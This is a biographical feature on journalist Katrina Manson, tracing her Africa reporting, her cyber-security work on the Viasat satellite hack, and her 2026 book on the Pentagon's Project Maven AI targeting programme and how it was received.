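# Katrina Manson: from Africa correspondent to reporter on military AI

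## Her career in outline and her reporting from Africa

Katrina Manson is a journalist at Bloomberg News, where she covers cyber security, emerging technology and their effect on national security. Her book *Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare* (W. W. Norton, March 2026) is a history of the Pentagon's best-known artificial intelligence programme. Earlier in her career, she reported from Africa for about twelve years, mainly for the news agency Reuters and then for the Financial Times (FT). She moved to Washington in 2017 to cover US foreign policy and defence for the FT, and joined Bloomberg in 2022.

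Manson's years in Africa are harder to date than her years in Washington. Chris Roush's *Manson moves to FT's DC bureau* (2017) gives 1 May 2017 as her first day in the Washington job but lists her Reuters postings without years. Roush's later notice, *Bloomberg hires FT's Manson to cover cybersecurity*, adds that she spent five years in Kenya for the FT, which puts her arrival in Nairobi at about 2012. Bradt Guides, the publisher of her travel books, says she covered Africa for twelve years. If those years ended with the move to Washington, they began in about 2005, which fits the publication of her first guidebook in 2006. The dates on her articles fix a few points in between.

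| When | Post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Editor of *Africa investor* magazine | None |
| Around 2006 | Living in Burkina Faso; also Reuters correspondent there, in years unknown | First edition of the guidebook |
| 2007 to 2008, at least | Reuters, Sierra Leone | Articles, October 2007 to October 2008 |
| Unknown | Reuters, Tanzania | None |
| 2010, at least | Reuters, Democratic Republic of Congo | Articles, July and October 2010 |
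| About 2012 to spring 2017 | FT East Africa correspondent, Nairobi | Five years, counted back from the Washington start |
| From 1 May 2017 | FT US foreign policy and defence correspondent, Washington | Notice of the appointment |
| From 2022 | Bloomberg News, Washington | Year of joining |

Project Maven, the subject of the book, is a programme that the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Officials at first described it in public as a way of sorting drone video. That requires computer vision, AI that finds and labels objects in images or video, such as a truck in hours of footage that an analyst would otherwise have to watch. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a software platform that puts many data feeds and AI tools on one digital map. The company Palantir built most of it. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a different kind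 of AI that developers train on text and that answers questions and summarises material. *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026) follows the programme from algorithms that identify targets to whole command systems. The African articles described below are unrelated to these subjects.

### Burkina Faso and Sierra Leone

Manson studied modern history and politics at Balliol College, Oxford, where she was, in Roush's words, a "prizewinning scholar". Roush also says that she edited *Africa investor* and wrote for newspapers and magazines from west and central Africa and from Afghanistan, but does not give the order of this work.

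Burkina Faso seems to have been an early stop. In Bradt Guides' *Burkina Faso*, she and her co-author, James Knight, recall arriving with little more French than they needed to order a sandwich, and finding somewhere to live in the capital, Ouagadougou, within three days. The first edition of their guide was *Burkina Faso* (2006), and the second was *Bradt Burkina Faso Guidebook* (2011). The guide includes lions and mask festivals, but it is mostly practical facts, such as which coach companies leave on time, what a bush taxi costs per hundred kilometres and how steeply the visa fee rose in 2010. The pair also wrote for the New Statesman about how Burkina Faso, one of the world's poorest countries, was preparing to argue its case at the World Trade Organization.

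Their second guidebook was to Sierra Leone. According to Bradt Guides' *Sierra Leone* (2025), Manson and Knight had to urge the company to publish the first edition, because the country was only just emerging from civil war. Bradt does not say what year that edition came out. The third edition, Knight and Manson's *Bradt Sierra Leone Guidebook* (2017), came out a few months after Manson moved to Washington, and a journalist living in Sierra Leone updated the fourth in 2025. Bradt says each of the two books was the first travel guide to its country, which is plausible, though Bradt is describing its own books.

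South Africa's Mail & Guardian published a good deal of Manson's Reuters reporting, which it still lists under her name. Many of the stories are about Sierra Leone's 2007 presidential election. Media authorities tried to tone down party broadcasts alleging executions and machete attacks. A tense run-off followed, with each side accusing the other of fraud, and the opposition leader, Ernest Bai Koroma, won on a promise to fight corruption. Another story covers Sierra Leone's arrest of eight Guineans, including military personnel and fisheries inspectors, over an alleged pirate attack on two fishing vessels.

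In October that year she wrote about tourism in Sierra Leone in Reuters' *Beaches may wash away Sierra Leone’s war image*. More than 30,000 tourists a year had visited the country in the 1980s, she reported, but the war of 1991 to 2002, which killed 50,000 people, had cut the number almost to nothing. At Boboh, a village south of the capital, Freetown, the only foreigners on the beach were development workers taking time off. Bimbola Carrol, a Sierra Leonean in London, was optimistic, and had set up a tourism website and wanted to move home and run a travel business.

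A year later the government sent demolition teams to the seafront. Manson's report, published in the Mail & Guardian as *Sierra Leone beach bars demolished in tourism revamp* (2008), described workers with axes and machetes reducing the bars along five kilometres of Freetown's Lumley Beach to rubble while soldiers and armed police pushed journalists back. The tourism minister, Hindolo Trye, called the bars illegal and unhygienic. He said they contributed nothing to the economy and that their owners had known since May or June that they had to leave. The owners said that nobody had consulted or compensated them. A dossier defending the bars put their contribution to the economy at 10.4 billion leones, or $4.25 million, and estimated that 394 people depended on them. The estimate came from an interested party, but it gave readers a figure to weigh against the minister's claim.

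The story quotes Mike Kargbo, a construction worker with Canadian citizenship who had returned to Sierra Leone and opened a beach bar in 2007. The government had been encouraging people who fled the war to come back and start businesses. Kargbo told Reuters that officials had asked for returning investors, "and this is your reward".

That May she wrote another story about money, this one on Charles Taylor, who was president of Liberia from 1997 to 2003. Taylor was then on trial before a UN-backed court on charges of fomenting Sierra Leone's civil war to get at the country's diamonds. He denied all the charges and said he was too poor to pay his lawyers. The Mail & Guardian published Manson's story as *Court chases $375m from Charles Taylor’s banks* (2008). In it, the chief prosecutor, Stephen Rapp, told Reuters that a London law firm had found records of two accounts in Taylor's name at Citibank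 in New York. Rapp alleged that at least 80% of Liberia's revenues had ended up in Taylor's private accounts. In one example he gave, officials paid $1,999,975 into the treasury in the morning and the same sum went into Taylor's account that afternoon.

Rapp said that $375 million had left the two accounts "over time", so the figure is a running total, though the article's opening sentence could easily be read to mean that Taylor emptied a balance of that size as he fell from power. Rapp also admitted that he did not know how much was left. Manson included a reply from Taylor's lead defence lawyer, Courtenay Griffiths, who said the prosecutors had produced no evidence that Taylor had hidden state funds. He also said the money had no bearing on the charges, and mattered only to whether the court should pay for Taylor's defence. Taylor testified the next year that there had been an account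 in his name, but that it had held government money for covert operations, according to International Justice Monitor's *Personal Bank Account in Charles Taylor’s Name Was a Covert Account* (2009).

### Congo

By July 2010 Manson was covering the Democratic Republic of Congo. On the evening of 2 July a fuel tanker overturned, leaked and then exploded in Sange, a town in the east of the country. UN and government officials told her that at least 230 people had died and 196 were injured, and the Mail & Guardian ran her story as *Fuel tanker explosion kills hundreds in DRC* (2010). The toll later rose to up to 269, according to Doctors Without Borders' *MSF Aids Victims of DRC Tanker Fire*.

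In such accidents the dead are often people who have gathered round the tanker. The provincial governor, Marcellin Cisambo, said that some had died trying to steal fuel but that most had been indoors watching the World Cup. Ghana, the last African team in the tournament, was playing Uruguay that night, and people without electricity at home had packed into makeshift cinemas. But Kiza Ruvinira, who found the bodies of his three children himself, said they had been watching the match and then ran out to see the petrol. Manson printed both accounts without trying to reconcile them, which was reasonable a day after the fire. Much of the rest of her report was about what a weak state could not do. The road had apparently crumbled under the truck, and UN peacekeepers flew some of the wounded to hospital because the government struggled to provide even basic services.

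Her biggest story from Congo came three months later. Bosco Ntaganda was a former rebel commander whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) wanted for enlisting and using child soldiers in 2002 and 2003. In 2009 he had made a deal with the Congolese government and aligned his mostly Tutsi rebel movement, the CNDP, with it. The UN peacekeeping mission gave logistical help to some army units fighting Rwandan Hutu rebels, and said the government had assured it that Ntaganda played no part in those operations. But Ntaganda told Manson he was "the number two" and military coordinator of the campaign. Reuters' *Congo war indictee says directs U.N.-backed ops* (2010) was the first report of him publicly claiming this role.

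Manson met Ntaganda twice. On 4 October they met in the town of Walikale, in front of UN peacekeepers, beside a football pitch that the mission used as a helicopter landing site. The next day she interviewed him for two hours in Goma, in a straw-fringed hut with armed guards. He wore a black cowboy hat, drank tea and moved between French, English and Swahili. He denied enlisting children and said he would not surrender to the court. Asked whether he had raped anyone, he boasted about how many women wanted him.

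Manson tested Ntaganda's claims, because a warlord's account of his own importance is weak evidence. General Dieudonne Amuli Bahigwa, whose deputy Ntaganda claimed to be, asked who had appointed him. The UN spokesman repeated that Ntaganda had no role and that the mission did not talk to him or sit in meetings with him. But UN, diplomatic and military sources told her that his command was an open secret, and one Western diplomat said Ntaganda had been in Walikale twice in three weeks to meet his officers. The article leaves his formal rank in doubt, but it makes the UN's position look very weak, because a man wanted by the ICC had just described his part in the campaign in sight of the mission's own soldiers. Anneke Van Woudenberg of Human Rights Watch told Manson that the mission should consider suspending its support at once.

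Ntaganda eventually surrendered at the US embassy in Rwanda in March 2013, and his trial opened in The Hague in September 2015, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). The court sentenced him to 30 years for war crimes and crimes against humanity (Human Rights Watch, *Congo Warlord Gets 30 Years*, 2019). When he first appeared before the judges, the American radio programme The World introduced Manson, who was by then working for the FT, as one of the last journalists to have interviewed him (*Congo’s Notorious ‘Terminator’ Bosco Ntaganda Appears Before ICC*, 2013). That could refer to the 2010 meetings or a later one.

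### Nairobi and Mogadishu

As the Financial Times' East Africa correspondent, Manson lived in Kenya and covered 13 territories, including Somalia. The paper's 2024 notice for the same post, *East Africa Correspondent*, gives some idea of the work, though it appeared well after she left. The editors wanted someone who could find business and economic stories in a region with few big listed companies and little reliable data, cover volatile elections and, very occasionally, report from a country at war.

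Her best-known article from these years, *Welcome to Mogadishu* (Manson, 2013), combines several of those tasks. It portrayed the Somali capital as trade returned after the country had gone 22 years without a functioning government. In a passage that Longreads picked out, traders had painted burgers, doughnuts, hairdryers and laptops on walls "where bullets once made their mark", to show passers-by what was for sale inside. Scaffolding was up, the fish and livestock markets were working again and women were swimming in the sea. Manson did not present the recovery as secure. A young fisherman, working on upturned boats among the ruins around the old port, told her he hoped that the government formed in 2012 would last. The article won the Press Award at the One World Media Awards in London on 6 May 2014.

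Manson's freelance articles from her African years, most of them hard to date, often look at how people make a living. She wrote for The Spectator about the trade in cast-off British and American clothes sold in African markets, and about counting the businesses in Helmand, the Afghan province better known for poppies and fighting. For The World she covered Kenya's exports of vegetables and flowers, which earned the country more than tourism did. The World also lists an article on Nigeria's space agency, which is about the closest these articles come to technology. Much of the rest deals with violence, usually through its effects on civilians, as in her New Statesman review of Ben Rawlence's book on Dadaab, the vast refugee camp.

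In 2016 she won an FT award for outstanding reporting in international affairs by a journalist under 40. Roush mentions the award but does not name the work that earned it. After leaving Africa, Manson was writing a book about money, power and influence networks there, according to an author note from her FT years in Washington. A bookseller still attaches that note to Manson and Knight's *Sierra Leone* (2025).

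## From US foreign policy to military technology, 2017 to 2024

Manson took up the FT's foreign policy and defence post in Washington within weeks of the launch of Project Maven, but she came to AI gradually, through reporting on Afghanistan, China and computer hacking. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, she says she began writing about the future of war in that job. Poorly equipped enemies had humbled the US in Afghanistan and Iraq, China was rising, and she watched the Pentagon turn to AI as a shortcut to staying ahead.

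She gives older reasons too. In 1999 she read Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who had asked a century earlier whether industrial weapons had made war impossible, and had expected them to bring stalemate and long wars. In 2009 she flew out of Afghanistan on a military plane with British soldiers whose friends had just died in combat. They told her that they were desperate to leave the military but could not get out of their contracts, and that no civilian would understand them. She chose these memories for a book on AI warfare, and her published work suggests that her subject changed more gradually.

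### Afghanistan and the rivalry with China

Manson travelled a good deal with the Pentagon in her FT job. Roush mentions trips to Afghanistan, the Munich Security Conference and the Navy Seals' base in San Diego, and a glimpse of North Korea. Roush also says Manson was particularly interested in competition between the US and China.

Her essay *Has America Had Enough of War?*, published in the year the last American troops left Kabul, dealt with both Afghanistan and China. Manson (2021) cited an estimated cost of $2 trillion and the view of most US veterans that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had not been worth fighting. She argued that the withdrawal was part of a wider doubt about American exceptionalism, the belief that the country is a unique force for good. If the doubters prevailed just as China was becoming a serious competitor, the US might deal with the rest of the world very differently.

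In *Financial Times ponders the end of American exceptionalism*, Andrew Bacevich (2021) wrote that most essays on America's role in the world are not worth reading, but that Manson's was the exception. He was hardly neutral, since he co-founded the Quincy Institute, which argues for military restraint, and Manson had described the institute as leading the movement she was writing about. He most praised her use of testimony from people who had fought in the two wars. She later used the same kind of source in her reporting on AI, interviewing the soldiers who had to work with the software.

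In October 2021 the FT published an interview with Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, partly in protest at the military's slow adoption of new technology. According to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), he told the paper that the US had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the AI race was already over. He also described cyber defences in some government departments as "kindergarten level". The outlets that picked up the interview credited the FT without naming a reporter, so it cannot safely be attributed to Manson, although the subject was on her beat.

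Chaillan blamed Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long American debates about the ethics of AI. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, did not really dispute this. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China* quotes him as saying that Chaillan was entitled to his views and that much work remained. But Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, said it was "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* reports that Chaillan called Iyer incompetent in reply but also backed down, saying that the US would lose if it did not wake up. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the result was "a done deal".

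Iyer was defending his own department and gave little evidence. The Next Web's opinion piece *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) offered a fuller rebuttal. It compared Google's market value of more than a trillion dollars with about $55 billion for Baidu, one of China's top AI companies, and cited the strength of American universities. This is a good answer to the claim that China led in AI generally, but it doesn't address Chaillan's complaint that the US military could not use what American companies had built.

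### Cyber security at Bloomberg

Bloomberg hired Manson in January 2022 to cover cyber security, but she kept reporting on the Pentagon's trouble with technology. In April she reported the departure of another official, Preston Dunlap, who said the US risked losing its technological edge and that the Pentagon should behave more like Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Japan Times' author page, *Katrina Manson*, lists that story and one from October about autistic people's skills in AI work.

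Much of what she wrote in 2023 was ordinary cyber news, often with colleagues. Insurance Journal carried her stories on sanctions against a Russian cybercrime gang, lobbying against new rules on disclosing hacks to investors, and an attack on the casino company MGM that left Las Vegas hotels using cash bars and paper vouchers.

Her biggest cyber story was about a hack that cut satellite internet connections across Ukraine and much of Europe on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Her Bloomberg Businessweek article *The Russian Hack Everyone Is Finally Talking About* (2023) opens with a Swedish software developer who travels by snowmobile to an isolated house in Lapland. She also explained the hack in a Bloomberg podcast, *How A Satellite Hack Became a Cybersecurity Wakeup Call* (2023).

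The attackers got into the ground network of the satellite's owner, the Californian company Viasat, without touching the satellite itself. They entered through a badly configured virtual private network, which is supposed to be a secure entrance, then moved to a server that manages the network and used it to send an instruction to customers' modems. The instruction overwrote part of each modem's memory, so the modem could no longer connect. More than 45,000 modems stopped working, and the companies took weeks to send out replacements. The intended victim was apparently the Ukrainian military, but the attack also cut off the systems monitoring 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. Manson pointed out that the attack raised the question of whether NATO could respond, because some of the countries affected were members.

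US intelligence took about four weeks to conclude that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible for the hack. American officials then worked to persuade the European Union, sharing extra intelligence with France and Germany. Viasat has referred only to "attackers". The governments have not published their evidence, and the Russian embassy told Manson the accusation was nonsense. Accounts also differ on how much the hack harmed Ukraine's army. Manson cited a Ukrainian cyber official who described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, though she added that Ukraine recovered very quickly with the help of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. An official quoted in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* denied that the effect was large.

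The Viasat story helps to explain how a cyber security reporter came to write about weapons. Ukraine's army depended on a commercial network that also served households, and then on Musk's Starlink. Manson told Bloomberg's listeners that governments and satellite companies did not trust each other enough, and that secrecy made this worse because officials classified much of what they knew about hacks on private companies. Much of her later reporting on AI is also about the Pentagon's dealings with companies whose technology it needs.

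By 2023 that technology included large language models. In July Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's digital and AI office was testing five of them to see whether they could help plan responses to a crisis or find internal information faster. OODA Loop, which summarised the report without naming its writer, says that Scale AI identified its Donovan product as one of the five. Air Force colonel Matthew Strohmeyer called an early test highly successful and very fast, though its speed does not show whether the answers were right.

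In October 2023 Manson reported on AI platforms for the combatant commands, the US military headquarters that each cover a region or a function. The platforms were meant to connect commanders with their forces and let them analyse more data at once. In May 2024 she reported that Microsoft had built an AI model for US spies that ran without an internet connection, a story listed in Fortune's *Katrina Manson*. She was still covering hacking in autumn 2024, when she reported on Chinese hackers inside American telephone networks. Bradt Guides' *Katrina Manson* lists her subjects as satellite hacking, spyware and the arrival of AI warfare.

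### The 2024 article on Project Maven

In February 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek published Manson's article on Project Maven. She discussed her findings that month in a Bloomberg podcast, *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024). Her account begins with Will Roper, who ran a then secret Pentagon office in the mid-2010s. Roper had noticed that technology companies could train software to recognise objects in photographs, and thought the military could find targets the same way. Sceptical officials made him prepare a tutorial to show it could work.

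An expert who tested the project's early algorithms told Manson they were not very good, because the military had no store of labelled pictures of tanks or weapons factories to train them on. Thousands of people had to label images by hand. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in the project, and the Pentagon had to find other partners.

The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation based at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, did much to move the project from recognising objects to firing at them. In 2020 Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel in charge of its weapons fire, began running exercises with live ammunition. An algorithm picked out a target, such as a tank, and a person then fired the weapon that destroyed it. The exercises showed that the army could connect the two steps, though hitting a practice target on a training range is much easier than finding an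 enemy who is hiding.

Manson also talked to Joey Temple, a targeting officer who had served five times in Iraq. Temple had turned down a demonstration of the Maven Smart System because he thought such tools did not work. He changed his mind in August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, when he watched people moving around the planes on a Maven screen. He still called himself a sceptic, and some of his subordinates refused to use the system.

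In 2023 Manson visited the base and saw the system, in a mock-up the army had made for her from unclassified satellite images of a real US operation some months before. It looked to her much like a map on a phone. Yellow boxes marked points of interest, such as ships, and blue boxes marked things not to hit, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces. She could see how the software presented its results, but not how often a yellow box was in the wrong place.

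Manson reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Experts told her the system's accuracy could fall to 30% in snow or cloud, or when it was looking for a new type of object. Much of the military's imagery came from the Middle East, so the algorithms did far worse over Ukraine. Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which by then ran most of Maven, told her that the system's biggest advantage was scale. Maven can find more tanks despite its lower accuracy if it gets through enough extra images. If analysts have time to open images containing 100 tanks, they will find 84, while a computer that gets through ten times as many images will find about 600 out of 1,000 and miss 400. These percentages don't measure how often Maven mistakes something like a bus for a tank, which matters more for civilians.

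The most newsworthy part of the article came from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command, the US military command for the Middle East. She told Manson that the command had practised with Maven for about a year and quickly began using it in real operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Maven helped identify and narrow down dozens of targets that US aircraft then struck in Iraq and Syria. The command was also using it to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. The US had already used Maven in 2022 to pass the locations of Russian equipment to Ukraine, but it was new to Manson for an official to describe how the US had found an enemy's equipment with AI and then hit it with its own weapons.

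This is good evidence that the US was using AI in real strikes, because Moore was a senior official speaking on the record about her own command. It is much weaker evidence that the AI worked well, because Moore did not say how many of the targets analysts would have found without it or how many of its suggestions they rejected. Officials told Manson that there would always be a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision to use force. She doubted that this settled the matter, since AI is meant to speed up decisions, possibly beyond what a person can follow. She also wondered whether an officer would be more likely to approve a target because an algorithm had suggested it.

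### The Georgetown study of the same unit

Six months later Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, through which the corps developed the Maven Smart System. They had no stake in Bloomberg's story, but they drew partly on press reports, relied on the same circle of people as Manson, and set out to learn from what they regarded as a success.

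Their best-known finding is that, in exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

Probasco's description of the work suggests how software worse than a soldier at recognising a tank could save so much labour. Without the Maven Smart System, staff had to collect images, seek permission, match weapons to targets and pass on orders largely by hand. The system put all of this on one screen. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute. Better connections alone could explain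 that gain, without any improvement in computer vision. The comparison with Iraq is also generous to the system, because it sets a peacetime exercise against a war.

Probasco largely supports Manson's reporting on reliability. Soldiers told her team that the algorithms got worse when the weather changed, and that they sometimes switched them off when accuracy dropped. They could also go back to the developers, who worked in 90-day cycles alongside the troops and at least 21 companies. But Probasco deliberately left out the details of the system and how the military used it because it was still in operation. The public therefore learned something from Manson's accuracy figures, rough as they are, that was not in the academic study.

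Probasco described the project's origins more fully than the podcast, which covered them mainly through Roper. She gave much of the credit to Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran the project from 2017, pushed it from intelligence work towards targeting, and devised the flexible contracts that kept companies coming in. When the Businessweek article appeared, Manson was still trying to persuade Cukor to talk to her.

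## How she reported the Project Maven book and how it was received

Manson says three experiences drew her to AI in war: reading Jan Bloch in 1999, her dozen years as a reporter in Africa, and the flight out of Afghanistan with British soldiers in 2009. Bloch's 1899 study, published in English as *Is War Now Impossible?*, gave her a historical question. The hope behind that question was that mass-produced weapons would make killing so quick and gruesome that no government would dare start a war, but Bloch expected stalemate rather than swift or decisive victories.

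Manson points out that Bloch came close to predicting the First World War, with its four years of trenches and 8.5 million combat deaths. But governments fought it anyway. She asks whether the likely calamity of sending AI into battle will make a great war impossible, or whether that hope will fail again. In a radio interview with Tonya Mosley, *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), she asked whether there is ever a way "to deliver palatable killing". The history of the rifles Bloch wrote about doesn't show how software will perform, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence when people promise that a new weapon will make wars shorter or cleaner.

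Manson says she saw in Africa how far policy was from reality, and she wanted to know how the theory of AI warfare would hold up in practice. Her 2010 interviews with Bosco Ntaganda are probably the best example of that gap in her earlier work, since the UN was denying that he had any part in a campaign he told her he was helping to run. The soldiers on the plane in 2009 showed her footage of explosions on their phones that they could not stop watching. She wondered whether AI could ease the suffering of people sent to fight.

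### From a magazine article to a book

When Manson began researching her Businessweek article on Project Maven, she did not know the name Maven Smart System. She told The Wire China that people were arguing about AI in war with almost no public examples of how an algorithm performs in combat or what a soldier does with it. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that kill, while military officials said AI would deter enemies and save lives. Manson wanted examples that would test both positions. In a podcast (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026), she added that the public also needed to know when officers had decided not to rely on an algorithm.

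The 18th Airborne Corps had given her an unclassified demonstration of the system for the article, and she had already interviewed General Jack Shanahan, the project's director and public face. But almost everyone she asked about the project's history told her to speak to its chief, Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran the work from day to day, though people also warned her that he would never talk.

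It took her almost a year to get a meeting. In mid-2024 she waited for him after work in the lobby of JPMorgan's New York office, and they sat facing each other in an empty staff café. He offered her water, took none and hardly let her write anything down. She felt that she was the one being interviewed. One line she remembered was "War is terrible", which he said three times.

Manson told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that she and Cukor spoke every Friday for a year after that. Cukor took a long time to decide to go on the record. She compares him to a medium-altitude drone because he would begin with the context of a question and circle closer to the detail. She says he never dodged a question but never gave her operational details. That makes him a source on what the project was for and how its members fought over it, but she needed other people to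 tell her what the software did in a particular operation.

Manson conducted more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents for the book, according to its publisher. Her interviewees included Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, according to Jakub Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). She also asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, and he replied that it is very difficult to know what is in the mind of your enemy.

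Manson also used documents, including internal papers, emails and notes, according to Pollard's *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*. In a 2017 draft paper she reviewed, Cukor wrote that the government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. Some of her material was public but easy to miss, such as the name of a programme for armed, self-steering jet skis, which she found in the Navy's budget documents. The name disappeared under the second Trump administration, but she found a programme that seemed to match it in every detail.

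### Drew and Kirsten Cukor

Cukor was a US military intelligence officer for about three decades. He went to Afghanistan in October 2001 with a computer so bulky it took up a seat on the helicopter to Kandahar. The fighting had blown in the windows of the room where he worked, and he told Manson the computer was mainly useful as a heater. In 2011 he helped bring Palantir's software to Afghanistan to track homemade bombs. He ran Project Maven until late 2021 and was leading JPMorgan's AI work when Manson first met him in 2024.

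He was aggrieved that the US had enormous firepower but often could not put it in the right place. Marines were dying from crude bombs while he kept records with office software. He came to believe that better information would save lives and that AI was the way to get it. He also insisted on sending barely tested systems into real wars, because he thought they would improve only through use.

Colleagues turned his name into a verb for working very long hours. One told Manson he was "a psychopath ... in the best way". The Marine Corps reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture in the project, as The Economist notes in its review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Some people accused him of favouring Palantir, which he strongly denies. As Manson understands it, nobody upheld the accusation, but she established that he used to spend hours at Palantir on Friday nights.

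People who knew Cukor's wife, Kirsten, suggested that Manson talk to her too. Kirsten told Manson that he would come home saying people accused him of building Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. She dislikes war, but has made peace with his work because she thinks anyone who wages war should do it ethically, and believes he does.

Kirsten Cukor once half joked to him that she might end up like the lady in the Winchester House, a widow from the family behind the Winchester repeating rifle. The widow kept building and rebuilding her home, and according to legend, the ghosts of people killed by the rifle haunted her. Cukor wondered if dead Russians would haunt her too. Manson named the book's penultimate chapter after the house.

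His wife is not an independent judge of his ethics, but her account is useful because she heard what he said at home during the project, and hindsight could have partly shaped the doubts he now describes. When Manson met him again, he spoke of "dark parts" to the technology and asked whether Americans were its best custodians.

### How far to trust the method

Long interviews with insiders are a good way to find out what people wanted and whom they fought with. For example, officials said in public that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but its founders, who would know, told Manson that they had targeting in mind from the start. But she also says that for several years people didn't use the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. Her case about the original aim must therefore rest partly on what people said later, and founders whose project has succeeded may remember having planned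 it all. Still, Manson told Hendrix that she could trace the intention "quite robustly".

Project Maven's budget is classified, and since soon after the Google protests of 2018 the programme has been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets reporters request government records. Kraus finds it hard to fathom how Manson learned so much. Most of what she learned came from people who chose to tell her, and outsiders cannot compare it with the full record.

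Jon Bateman, who hosted the Carnegie Endowment podcast, is a former civilian adviser at the Pentagon who was once briefed by the Maven team. He thought Manson had captured the mood of that time remarkably well, but told her that he was really not sure how the military was using AI in the war with Iran, and that her new details were about operations from years ago. Manson is open about such gaps. Officials assured her that military chatbots check a commander's question for problems, such as a bias towards escalation, before answering, but she told Mosley, "I haven't seen that happen in real life."

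Cukor's place at the centre of the book is a bigger worry. Kraus says readers might wonder whether Manson "sometimes received a curated view of Maven", though he does not say that she did. Cukor has a reputation to protect and an accusation of favouritism to answer, and his past is useful to him in business. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* lists an article he wrote for Fortune in May 2026 about companies making the mistakes that he and his colleagues almost made at the Pentagon. A year of weekly conversations with him could also lead any writer to see events as he does.

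But Manson told Hendrix, "I'm not a think tank. I don't share the US military position." She said she tries to be as unbiased and balanced as possible, and the book mostly bears that out. She includes the reprimand and the complaints about Palantir. She also reports that the early team celebrated a job applicant who said he wanted to "reduce the non-American population", and offered him the job. Cukor can hardly have controlled a book that includes that story. She may still have given too much weight to his account of disputed decisions that few others witnessed.

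### Publication and reviews

W. W. Norton published *Project Maven* on 24 March 2026, less than a month after the US and Israel went to war with Iran. The US was using the Maven Smart System in that war, so interviewers wanted Manson to explain the news as much as the book. An author's note calls it her first book, though she had already written guidebooks to Burkina Faso and Sierra Leone with James Knight.

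Most reviewers admired the book, above all for its reporting. The Economist called it "one of the most important books on war and technology in many years". It highlighted Manson's evidence that algorithms trained in one place fail in another, and that officials had misled the public by presenting Maven as only an intelligence tool. Kraus praised her neutral tone and her habit of setting out conflicting views. He thought the closest comparison might be Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

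The publisher also quotes Lawrence Freedman in Foreign Affairs ("well-told and definitive"), Fred Kaplan in The New York Times ("Deeply researched and breezily written") and The New Yorker ("unflaggingly well-reported"), where Lewis-Kraus (2026) discussed the book in *The Bots of War*. Publishers choose the most favorable lines, so these quotes are weaker evidence of the book's reception than the full reviews. Analysts have also started to use the book as a source. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the book's interviews to explain the platform.

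Pollard, a former US intelligence officer, gave the book the top rating of four "trench coats" but thought it risked overstating how new AI warfare is, because armies have always used technology to kill more efficiently. He partly took this back by saying that the speed of these systems could reduce a person to approving what the machine has prepared. He also complained that the "maverick-versus-bureaucrat trope", with visionaries in the field and dullards at headquarters, "occasionally shows through too clearly".

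That second complaint is more damaging, because one would expect this fault in a book whose main source is a rebel. Other reviews suggest Pollard was right. The Economist wrote of a "team of mavericks", and in The Spectator's *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), Jonathan Boff described a misfit band that succeeds by breaking the rules while vested interests obstruct it at every turn. Some of the bureaucrats may have had good reasons to resist software that did not yet work.

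Boff found the book "lively and at times terrifying", but doubted that AI was changing war as much as the hype suggests. He wrote that after an initial flurry the US was striking Iran at roughly the pace of its 2003 attack on Iraq, and that drones and AI had produced stalemate in Ukraine. He also thought that Maven was "answering the wrong question", because America loses by choosing the wrong wars. Manson largely shares this objection to the Pentagon. She told Hendrix that the US had not achieved its own aims in Iran despite striking a huge number of targets, and cited the former defence secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy.

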